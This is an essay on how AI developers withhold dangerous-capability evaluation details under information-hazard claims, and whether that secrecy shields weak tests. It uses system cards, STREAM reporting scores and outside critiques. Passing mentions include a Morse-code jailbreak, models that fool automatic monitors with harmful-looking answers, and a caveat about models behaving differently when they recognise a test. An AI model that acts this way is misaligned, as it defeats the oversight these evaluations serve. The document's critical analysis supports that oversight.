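# Information-hazard claims and the scrutiny of AI safety evaluations

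## Safety evaluations and the reasons for withholding their details

Companies that build large AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. The company describes its tests and conclusions in a model report, often called a system card, published alongside the model.

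Some model reports give a conclusion but leave out much of the test behind it. One reason developers offer is a hazard claim, meaning a statement that the missing details would help people do harm. Critics object that hazard claims let weak tests pass as strong ones, since outside experts cannot point out flaws in work they cannot see. The incubator Nonlinear also lists this as a drawback of secrecy in general in its digest of writing on the subject. Defenders answer that some details are dangerous and that nobody can take them back after publication.

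### From a test to a release decision

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research institute Epoch AI, compares three sets of test items, the questions or tasks that a model has to work through. The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark consists of textbook-level multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. LAB-Bench has multiple-choice questions on general laboratory work, such as designing protocols and interpreting figures. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally learn by working in a lab. Epoch AI considers the VCT substantially more informative about real biological risk than the other two.

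The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal earns no credit even if the model could have answered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. For several of the biology scores, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model with its harmlessness safeguards removed, and the human testers generally had extended reasoning, web search and research tools switched on. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic believes this makes no significant difference to its conclusions.

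Evaluators disagree about how much elicitation is enough. One of Anthropic's tests compares the model with 57 human participants at modelling and designing RNA sequences. The humans could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. The reviewers worry that the score understates what the model can do, a concern they could raise only because Anthropic had published the model's resource limits.

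The developer compares the model's score with a threshold, which Anthropic set differently for different tests. For two long virology tasks, which ask the model to plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish, the threshold was 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the VCT, the threshold was the average score of human experts, 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. Another test asks the model to design DNA fragments that slip past the screening at DNA-synthesis companies. Even the lower of its two levels of concern required the model to meet all five grading criteria for all ten target pathogens, and the model did so for only one. Anthropic also discloses, without giving dangerous details, that the automatic grader may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work, and that the company plans to drop the test.

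Company policies define their thresholds by what a model can do, so someone still has to judge what the scores mean. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes countermeasures. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons, and CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to new weapons.

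Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may cross CB-1, and it treats the model as if it does. It concluded that the model does not cross CB-2, relying more on the opinions of experts who had tried the model than on test scores. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the biology experts' median was 2. No expert placed it at the level of a world-leading specialist. The LessWrong reviewers think the panels may have had fewer than ten experts in total, but they agree with the conclusion.

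Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 is a below-threshold claim, meaning a conclusion from test results that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A company's safeguards depend on such claims. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public with safeguards that block high-risk biology work, and it restricts Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards are looser, to vetted users. OpenAI's policy is similar. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and added safeguards to match, but judged them below High in AI self-improvement. Two months later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encryption of the stored model, and monitoring of the model's work both inside and outside the company.

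Developers often add safeguards without being sure that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra precautions in 2025 because testing had raised an alert or could not rule out serious help with weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore largely stopped claiming that their leading models are below the lower biological threshold. The below-threshold claims that remain tend to concern more demanding abilities, where a mistaken claim would have worse consequences.

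### What an information hazard is

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He explicitly declines to weigh these harms against the benefits of openness, which he says anyone would have to do before reaching a considered view on policy. A developer can therefore be right that a document contains an information hazard and still be wrong to withhold it.

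Bostrom classifies information hazards by the form in which the information is transferred, and the forms that matter most for safety tests are data, ideas and attention. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In an evaluation, the obvious example would be a model's correct and complete answer to a weapons question.

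An idea hazard is a general idea that can create risk even without technical details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Proof that something can be done may also encourage others to try. Publishing a test built around a route to harm that nobody had discussed in public could pose this hazard even with every technical detail redacted.

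Facts that are already on the internet can still create an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm faces a huge number of possible methods, and drawing attention to the potent ones shortens the search. But Bostrom also notes that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. A hazard claim in a model report gives adversaries a small public signal of the same kind.

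Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards is much broader than what developers usually mean by the term. It includes the risk that a rival firm obtains one's intellectual property and the risk of embarrassment. In his sense, a company that hid a test because the test was shoddy would also be managing an information hazard. The hazard claims discussed here are narrower and assert that misuse of the information could endanger other people.

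### What developers withhold, and how they explain it

The parts of an evaluation that a developer may keep back are mostly the steps described above:

- test items, with their answer keys;
- prompts, meaning the exact instructions to the model, along with the tools and the number of attempts;
- transcripts, the full record of what the model wrote and did on a task;
- threat models, the developer's account of who might cause harm, by what route, and which steps would stop them;
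- thresholds, either the number itself or the reasoning that ties the number to a real ability.

Developers differ in which evaluation details they publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. Each contained useful details that the others lacked. Because the tests were not identical, the comparison proves little about any single omission, but it suggests that danger does not explain every gap.

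When developers explain why they withhold details, the explanation can be very short. Bengio and colleagues write that developers report chemical and biological results in varying detail, or that the results are "withheld entirely due to sensitivity concerns". The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists tests by developer, and its only remark on a biology test by the firm Gryphon Scientific is "not published". Anthropic's 2026 card links to a file named "Redacted Risk Report", but a reader cannot learn from the word "redacted" alone why anyone made a given cut. Google gave a fuller reason on a different subject, its training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the university's scoring of developers' openness, Google argued that detailed reporting could expose it to attacks on its data and privacy, and concluded: "we do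 not publicly disclose further details for security reasons". Stanford scored Google 0 on that item.

"Sensitivity" covers legal risk as well as danger. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers who run or publish a study of AI help with weapons may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and that governments classify much of the relevant data. Researchers therefore often replace the dangerous procedure with a benign proxy task, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to develop the VCT, similarly left overtly hazardous material out of the test. It has published an unreleased OpenAI model's score of 52.0%, which was higher than the score of any human expert who took the test. Tests designed this way contain less information that needs to be withheld, but they also measure the feared harm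 less directly.

Danger is distinct from two other reasons for secrecy, which would apply equally to a harmless test. The first is contamination. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published question and its answer can end up in the training data, and a later model may then remember the answer instead of working it out. Bengio and colleagues warn that test scores can overstate ability when this happens. A developer would have the same reason to hide a set of arithmetic problems. The second reason is commercial, since competitors could benefit from a clever elicitation method or a test that was expensive to build. Bostrom calls this an intellectual property hazard. Contamination stops mattering once testers retire the test, commercial value fades as rivals catch up, and the danger lasts as long as the information is useful to an attacker. If a developer reports only that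 details were "withheld", readers cannot tell which of these reasons apply, or for how long.

### An invented report

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to illustrate the dispute. Suppose that the biology section of a model report consists of two sentences.

> The model scored 12.5%, below our 20% threshold. The test is withheld as hazardous.

The developer reports a score and a threshold, and implies that the model lacks the dangerous ability and so may be released without stronger safeguards. It also claims that the test as a whole is an information hazard, without singling out the items, the prompts or the transcripts. It has not disclosed what the model had to do, how many questions there were, whether the testers removed the model's tendency to refuse, how many attempts the model had, or why the threshold is 20% and not 10% or 30%.

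Both sentences may be true, but they could come from a careful team that put hundreds of hard questions to a model without safeguards, or from a team that put a handful of questions to a model trained to refuse.

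## The argument that secrecy protects weak evaluations

Critics of a report like the invented one usually do not claim to know that its test was bad. They complain that nobody outside the company could find out, and that the company has little reason to run a better test next time. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A test can be weak in ways that only its details show.
2. The people who publish a result gain when it is reassuring.
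3. A hazard claim gives them an excuse to withhold the details.
4. Outsiders cannot check the hazard claim.
5. So the published conclusion carries little evidence.
6. The pressure to improve the test also disappears.

Every step has a decent objection, and some of the steps survive only in a weaker form.

### Weak tests and welcome results

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list assumptions that a developer relies on when it draws a conclusion from a test. The developer must have thought of the ways someone could do harm with the model, its proxy tasks must be good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and its elicitation must have brought out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well. A reader cannot assess any of them from a score alone.

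A single hidden choice can have a large effect on a score. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, describes how Google DeepMind reported a model's score on its only test of AI research ability as about 0.15, counting a single attempt. DeepMind later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Outsiders cannot fully make up for missing evaluation details by testing a model after its release. Anything they find comes too late for the release decision. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), for example, mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that came to light only after release. Outsiders also test the model with its safeguards on, so a refusal tells them little about what it could do without them. Most outsiders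 cannot test a model at all if the company restricts it to vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1.

Developers have reason to prefer below-threshold results, which spare them the cost of stronger safeguards and may let them release models sooner. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which covers models that companies use in-house, notes that developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* draws a comparison with tobacco companies, which spent decades paying for "evidence" that cast doubt on the harms of smoking.

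But AI companies also publish plenty of alarming results. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, and said it was too dangerous for public release. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats such announcements as advertising and suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to build excitement about an unfinished model before the company's stock-market listing. A commenter replied that describing your own product as extremely dangerous "is not a common marketing tactic", and that Anthropic also admits to errors that outsiders would struggle to find.

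The commenter's reply is good, but it doesn't refute most of step 2. A company has little to lose by saying that its model has reached a threshold when it already has the safeguards for that level. It has much more to lose by saying so about the next threshold, and most of the remaining below-threshold claims are about that one. This incentive is a reason to want a second opinion, though it doesn't prove that anyone has skewed a result.

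### Hazard claims as an excuse

Companies also leave out harmless details without making any hazard claim. Stein-Perlman found that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often gave strong biology scores without explaining why the company still considered the model safe. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not say what result would have convinced it that they had crossed that line. Such an explanation would be of little use to an attacker, so hazard claims cannot be the whole reason reports lack detail.

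Still, a hazard claim changes how readers take an omission. They may attribute an unexplained gap to carelessness and ask about it. Once the company has called the missing detail dangerous, leaving it out looks responsible and asking for it looks reckless. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), a blog post about AI alignment researchers, describes a similar pattern. Someone who calls an idea too dangerous to share seems clever and conscientious, and nobody can challenge that reputation because nobody sees the idea. When the author saw some of these ideas, they had often been in the public literature for years, with mixed results. The post rests on personal observation of a small community. A company with lawyers and a written safety policy is in a different position, but it too risks little by exaggerating a hazard claim that nobody can examine.

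A more serious objection to step 3 is that the details critics most need may be among the dangerous ones. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system "could be sensitive to share". A prompt that gets unusually good virology answers from a model is evidence that the testers elicited its capabilities well, but is also what a misuser would want.

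The overlap is only partial, though. Readers could judge a test much better if they knew the number of questions, the number of attempts, whether the testers had removed the model's refusals and how human experts scored. These facts would rarely help an attacker. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points to drug companies, which keep their synthesis routes secret but publish trial protocols and data on adverse events. Step 3 is therefore a fair criticism of the invented report, whose authors withhold the whole test in one sentence. It is a much weaker criticism of a developer that holds back ten prompts and publishes the rest.

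A reader would normally have to see a detail to decide whether it is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the general problem as an information asymmetry, in which developers know how their models performed on internal evaluations and what safety problems arose during development, but do not disclose much of this.

Step 4 is wrong if "outsiders" means everyone outside the company, because some outsiders do get access. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) note in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that Anthropic's policy provides for external reviewers to receive private versions of its risk reports. OpenAI's recent system cards describe work by external evaluators, including the US and UK government bodies that test AI models.

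The general reader then has to judge the reviewers instead, and often cannot do that either. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of existing evaluation reports, found that most omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and type of access to the model.

### What the conclusion is still worth

*Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, on the computer scientist Cal Newport's website, takes step 5 to its extreme and proposes to "almost entirely discount" what AI companies claim until others can verify it. That goes too far. A company that lies about a test risks exposure by an employee, a reviewer or a later incident, and a company whose earlier reports held up deserves some trust. A more defensible version of step 5 is that an unverified evaluation's conclusion deserves only as much weight as the company's word, however precise the score looks.

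A different objection to step 5 is that publication would not help much. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, current tests are in general "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability. If a conclusion is doubtful even when all the details are published, withholding them cannot weaken it much.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this always holds. A red-team evaluation is a test in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can change a reader's belief under a fixed testing budget. A test of modest size that finds nothing is strong evidence if the harmful behaviour is common enough, but no test of feasible size is enough if the behaviour is rarer than a rate Kaur calculates.

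Suppose testers send a model 100 independent prompts and get no harmful answers. If the model gave harmful answers 5% of the time, the chance of this result would be 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. The result is therefore about 169 times as likely from a model that never gives harmful answers, which makes it strong evidence against a 5% rate. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of the same result would be 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%. It would then be only 1.1 times as likely from the harmless model, so it would barely help testers distinguish a 0.1% rate from zero.

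To make this calculation, the reader needs to know the number of prompts and have some reason to believe they were good. A developer could publish the number 100 without publishing any of the prompts. The secrecy that most weakens step 5's conclusion is often about facts like this, which are hard to describe as hazardous.

Step 6 depends on what critics do with published tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* describes outside scrutiny of methods as a main benefit of publishing, because evaluators learn from one another's mistakes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* makes the same case for safeguards, where outside experts can find weaknesses that the developer then fixes. The LessWrong reviewers' complaint about the RNA test was this kind of scrutiny.

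"Disappears" is too strong. A company needs good tests for its own sake, and its staff and confidential reviewers can object to bad ones. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look. Navaie coded ten published papers on alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. This was a small pilot with one coder, and Navaie puts the upper end of the plausible rate at 27.8%. Any critic could examine those papers, so secrecy was not the main obstacle. Withholding a test makes outside correction impossible in a field where it is already uncommon.

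### False, unsupported and uncheckable claims

People in this dispute tend to confuse three complaints about the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The claim is false if the model has the ability. It is unsupported if the evidence does not justify it, even if it is true. It is uncheckable if the audience cannot find out whether the evidence justifies it.

According to Stein-Perlman, Meta concluded from its own tests that a model had no dangerous cyber abilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still thinks the conclusion was correct, but Meta's tests had not shown it.

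Outsiders cannot check the invented report, but the careful team in that example would still have good evidence for its two sentences. To conclude that a test was bad, critics who cannot see it need a further argument, such as evidence that the same company's earlier tests were bad.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out some observation that someone could in principle make. A below-threshold claim usually meets this standard. For example, "This model cannot produce a working plan for making the pathogen" would be false if the model produced one. The standard does not address who is able to make the observation. But Popper also thought that science depends on people trying hard to refute its claims, and they need access to do that.

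Navaie applies this idea to AI safety and proposes treating every safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests. A test is severe if it would probably have revealed the ability being tested for if the model had it. On this view, the 0.1% of cases in which the model failed are more informative than a 99.9% success rate, because the safety claim has to rule out those failures. A reader who has the score but neither the questions nor the failures cannot tell how severe the test was.

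A claim can therefore be testable for one audience and not for another. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper on a model called Frontier-7B, whose authors conclude from 2,400 prompts that it stays below a threshold for help with weapons. A confidential panel receives the prompts, the grading rules and access to the model, and finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope. But the panel also records three caveats:

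- The AI judge that graded the answers disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the authors had not carried this error through to the comparison with the threshold.
- The authors had not tested the model with the software that lets it act as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps.
- They had not checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

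A panel member could have refuted the claim, but someone who read only the public sentence could not refute it or discover its caveats, and would have to rely on the panel.

Access alone is not enough if a company never states a falsification condition, which is a result, named in advance, that would make it give up its conclusion. Without one, the company can reinterpret an awkward score after seeing it. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that the model had outgrown the LAB-Bench biology test, so a low score could no longer rule out danger. As Stein-Perlman points out, Anthropic did not repeat this warning in the Claude 4 report and simply stated that the models were below the threshold. It may have had a good reason, but it did not give one. A falsification condition is usually safe to publish, since it can often be just a number and a sentence explaining why that number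 matters.

### Pretexts and honest mistakes

The accusing version of the argument is that a company knows or suspects that its test is weak and uses danger as a pretext to hide it. Navaie warns that exceptions for information hazards could become "a cover for selective opacity" if nobody sets out who decides on them, by what criteria and with what accountability. Navaie does not accuse any particular company of this. Such accusations are hard to prove for much the same reason that hazard claims are hard to refute. The proof would have to come from the withheld material or from the company's internal messages.

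The other version of the argument does not assume dishonesty. Suppose a team sincerely and correctly believes that its test is too dangerous to publish, but its automatic grader marks some correct answers as wrong. An outside virologist would have noticed, but none sees the test, so the team uses the same grader on the next model and gets another low score. Mistakes like this are more likely to survive when they are reassuring. A surprisingly high score might delay a release, so someone would look for the cause, whereas people have less reason to question the low score they hoped for.

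*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* mostly assumes good faith, and only a late section deals with cynical people who use secrecy to avoid questions or isolate colleagues. The post's main point is that secrecy prevents the people keeping the secret from learning. People who think their idea is dangerous are less likely to search the literature for it or try it out, so they go on overrating it.

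Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* makes a similar allowance for companies that exaggerate what their models can do, because it is hard to know how well a model performs. Readers who trusted Google's announcement of its PaLM model would have overrated it relative to OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.5. PaLM often did worse when users asked it to reason in steps, a technique that helps most models.

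The honest version is the stronger argument. It does not need step 2, because the evaluators may not want a particular result, or step 4, because the hazard claim may be true and everyone may know it. Even then, the evaluators lose the corrections that critics would have provided. Proving that the material is dangerous answers the accusation of bad faith but does not replace the missing critics. The remedies also differ, since penalties for false hazard claims might deter a dishonest company, while an honest one mainly needs qualified outsiders to review its work in confidence.

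Critics often call the result safety-washing, which here means presenting weak or irrelevant evidence as proof that a system is safe. Secrecy makes this easier because readers cannot see how weak the evidence is, but a company can also do it openly by citing a test that has little to do with the danger. Ren and colleagues (2024) use the word differently, for presenting capability gains as safety gains, as when a developer reports progress on a "safety" benchmark but the score rose only because the model became more capable in general.

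The problem Ren and colleagues describe can arise even when every detail of the benchmark is public. It is also unlikely to affect a claim that a model falls below a dangerous-capability threshold, because more capable models tend to score higher on dangerous-capability evaluations and so look less safe.

### Evidential inversion

Vishwarupe and colleagues give the argument its most general form. They write that in most of machine learning, researchers expect more disclosure as a claim becomes more consequential, but that in the safety of the most advanced models the reverse is often true. They call this an "evidential inversion". Their paper, a proposal to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, covers claims used to justify a decision. "The model scores 80% on this benchmark" is descriptive and falls outside its scope, unless it is used to argue that the model is safe enough to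 release.

They sort these claims into five types and list what readers typically do not get to see.

| Type of claim | Example from Vishwarupe and colleagues | What is usually missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a public benchmark | The prompts, the raters' instructions, the reason for the threshold |
| Alignment reduction | Training with human feedback cuts toxic outputs by 80% | The model that scored answers during training, the evaluation pipeline |
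| Red-team summary | An outside team found no help with weapons above the threshold | The test protocol, the reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | Training on written principles makes the model refuse 99% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safeguards) | The jailbreaks, the grading rubric |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | A clear method, independent access, testers from outside the company |

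A second table ranks claims by consequence and by how easily others can reproduce them. Standard image-recognition results have low to moderate consequences, and researchers publish the code, the model and a fixed test set. Red-team summaries about weapons have very high consequences and usually consist of prose without a protocol. The table rates reproducibility as "near zero" for the overall conclusions of model reports, which may shape government policy.

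These rankings are the authors' judgement. They draw on the 2025 edition of Stanford's transparency index, in which developers averaged 40 points out of 100, but the index covers openness in general, not just openness about dangerous tests. The pattern also has an innocent explanation, since the danger that makes claims about weapons consequential is also a reason to keep the tests private. We should therefore expect some inversion even if every hazard claim is true.

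The right-hand column of the first table is better evidence for the critics. Readers do not get the jailbreaks, which could help someone misuse a model, but they also do not get the instructions to raters or the reason for a threshold, which seem unlikely to help with misuse in most cases.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also argue that the problem is one of measurement as well as openness. Researchers have found that comparisons of how often attacks on different models succeed often reflect how each team measured success. Others have shown that a model can give useless answers that look harmful and fool the automatic monitors testers rely on. Scientists normally catch such distortions by repeating one another's tests, but they cannot do that here.

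Their main example is Mythos Preview, which they chose because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure regime they could observe. Anthropic published a technical report and an updated risk assessment, and two British bodies, the government's AI Security Institute and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute, published independent evaluations. Even so, key sections of the risk report remain redacted, many of the capability results rest on Anthropic's internal methods, and third parties cannot reproduce the safety claims. The authors do not allege bad faith or ask companies to publish dangerous material. They ask for confidential review or, failing that, a narrower claim.

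### Secret evidence of danger

The same reasoning applies to people who use secret evidence to argue that AI is dangerous. *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper about openly released language models. 1a3orn read the paper as a case for banning powerful open models, though several commenters disputed that reading. According to the post, the best evidence came from statements by Anthropic that rested on data "no one outside of Anthropic can even see". Most of the other evidence came from one experiment without a control group, so nobody could tell whether the participants would have done just as well without a language model.

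A SecureBio employee replied in the comments on *Propaganda or Science* that people who work on biological risk often have evidence they think would be dangerous to share, such as realistic ways for non-experts to recreate the 1918 influenza virus. The employee said outsiders should understand that these researchers base their views partly on evidence they cannot publish, but conceded that someone who misinterprets a secret example is still wrong.

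Another commenter accepted this but said that an organisation seeking laws based on secret information should be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence, funding and bias. The commenter wanted it to state its reasoning plainly, explain what would count as evidence that language models do not add to the risk, and pay trusted opponents to work with it. Critics of reassuring model reports also ask for falsification conditions and outside reviewers. The SecureBio employee doubted that laws based on secrets are so unusual, since governments rely partly on intelligence when they make laws about nuclear secrets and spying. Someone else cited the intelligence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which turned out to be wrong.

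The incentives in step 2 can reverse here, because an organisation that exists to reduce a risk may gain from showing that the risk is large. A false alarm may lead to needless restrictions on useful technology, while false reassurance may lead to a release that nobody can undo. This difference could justify a company in holding back its own model on evidence it cannot share, but it is a weaker justification for restricting everyone else.

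Critics in the thread also discussed a SecureBio study of whether openly released models would help people obtain pandemic viruses. It had no control group either, but readers could see this from the published paper, and one of its authors joined the discussion and accepted some of the criticism as justified. Nobody could check Anthropic's unpublished data in this way.

Mythos Preview raised similar doubts. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that cybersecurity experts agreed its capabilities mattered but did not all accept the most alarming claims. In AI Now Institute's *Safety First Puts Anthropic Ahead in Game of AI Spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, objected that Anthropic did not compare the model with existing automated security tools or report a false positive rate. She argued that withholding the model "obscures experts'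 abilities to independently validate" Anthropic's claims.

A critic could use the details that Anthropic did publish. The company had tested whether Mythos Preview could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and the model was widely reported to have succeeded 72% of the time. *Against Credulous AI Hype* points out that the test version of Firefox lacked some critical defences, and that nearly all the successes relied on two flaws that developers have since fixed. With those two flaws removed, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

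## What omitted test details can change

Critics could recalculate the Firefox result because Anthropic had published enough about the test. Model reports usually give readers less detail, and the missing details can greatly change what a score means.

### What the reports leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, is the most careful count of missing details. It scored the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) based the checklist on shortcomings they had seen in earlier reports and revised it after comments from outside reviewers. The checklist came out after the three reports, so a low score doesn't mean that a developer ignored it.

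STREAM has 28 criteria. They cover the danger the test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's ability, how well the model and any human comparison group did, and how the developer interpreted the results. Some criteria depend on whether the graders are human or automatic, so at most 23 normally apply at once. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

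For most tests, two scorers worked independently, and then all three met to settle disagreements. Only one scorer made the first pass on the Gemini report. The scorers sent their draft judgements to the companies' safety teams and invited objections. All three had helped to write STREAM, and they say that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores.

Counting the best example of each criterion from any report, the scorers found that developers had at least partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria and fully satisfied 8. No single test came close to that total. OpenAI's report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biology questions. Anthropic's highest count for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. All three used a version of the VCT, the virology test,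 but only DeepMind gave uncertainty ranges for its scores, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for comparison.

No report met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these:

- an example question from the test;
- a full account of the elicitation;
- a falsification condition for the overall conclusion.

The lack of an example matters most for private tests. Anthropic's report described one set of 33 private questions as covering biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". A reader can't tell whether these questions test recall of facts or reasoning and planning, which raise very different levels of concern. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. Publishing one question would also do little to contaminate later training data.

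Many reports gave some basic information on elicitation, but not enough for readers to judge whether a more tailored effort would have raised the score. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have security or commercial reasons for not disclosing more. STREAM gives credit for a detail withheld as sensitive if an outside party attests to it.

It is harder to excuse OpenAI and Anthropic for not explaining what combination of results would have changed their conclusions. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for internal use, and Anthropic published a threshold for many individual tests. In a cybersecurity example from Stein-Perlman, OpenAI concluded that its models were not dangerous partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and readers could not tell how much higher the score would have to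 be to change OpenAI's conclusion.

Developers reasonably object to fixing such numbers in advance, because nobody yet knows exactly how test scores translate into real danger, and a rigid rule could force a bad decision. Reed and colleagues ask only that a developer publish a set of results that would indicate a substantial increase in risk. The developer could revise its interpretation later.

Some developers reported less. In the July 2025 edition of *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability tests to list for DeepSeek's R1 model. In the November edition, it noted that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cover chemical risk. Anthropic's 2026 report does include chemistry experts' opinions.

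There seems to be no published STREAM scoring of a 2026 report, so the study describes reporting as it was in spring 2025. More recent but less specific evidence comes from Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, which looked for results that counted harmful outputs. Only one result included the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials, and none included the information needed to tell how independent the trials were of one another.

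Stanford's *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The companies generally published test results but said too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not judge whether a model had been trained on the test questions.

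Part of the fall in the average may come from the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators and made several of them stricter. Companies were also less cooperative, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. In the 2024 edition, companies that submitted reports published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which suggests that they had no strong reason for withholding at least some of it earlier.

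The 2025 scores were still current in April 2026, when Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reported on Stanford's wider survey of AI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its own AI Safety Index, in which no company scored above C+. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. The Safety Index grades safety practice as a whole, so it provides little evidence of whether companies now describe their tests better.

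### Scores that changed on a second look

Missing details matter more when different reasonable choices lead to different scores, as they sometimes do. The VCT figures below come from Reed and colleagues, who took them from OpenAI's o3 report and SecureBio's paper on the test. The other figures come from Stein-Perlman's June 2025 post.

| Test | Developer's score | Other score | What differed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
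| VCT, OpenAI's o1 and o3 | 59% and 59% | 35% and 44% (SecureBio) | Choosing one correct answer, or finding all of them |
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability | about 0.15 | about 0.72 (Google DeepMind) | One attempt, or several |
| Part of RE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | Different teams and, probably, different elicitation |
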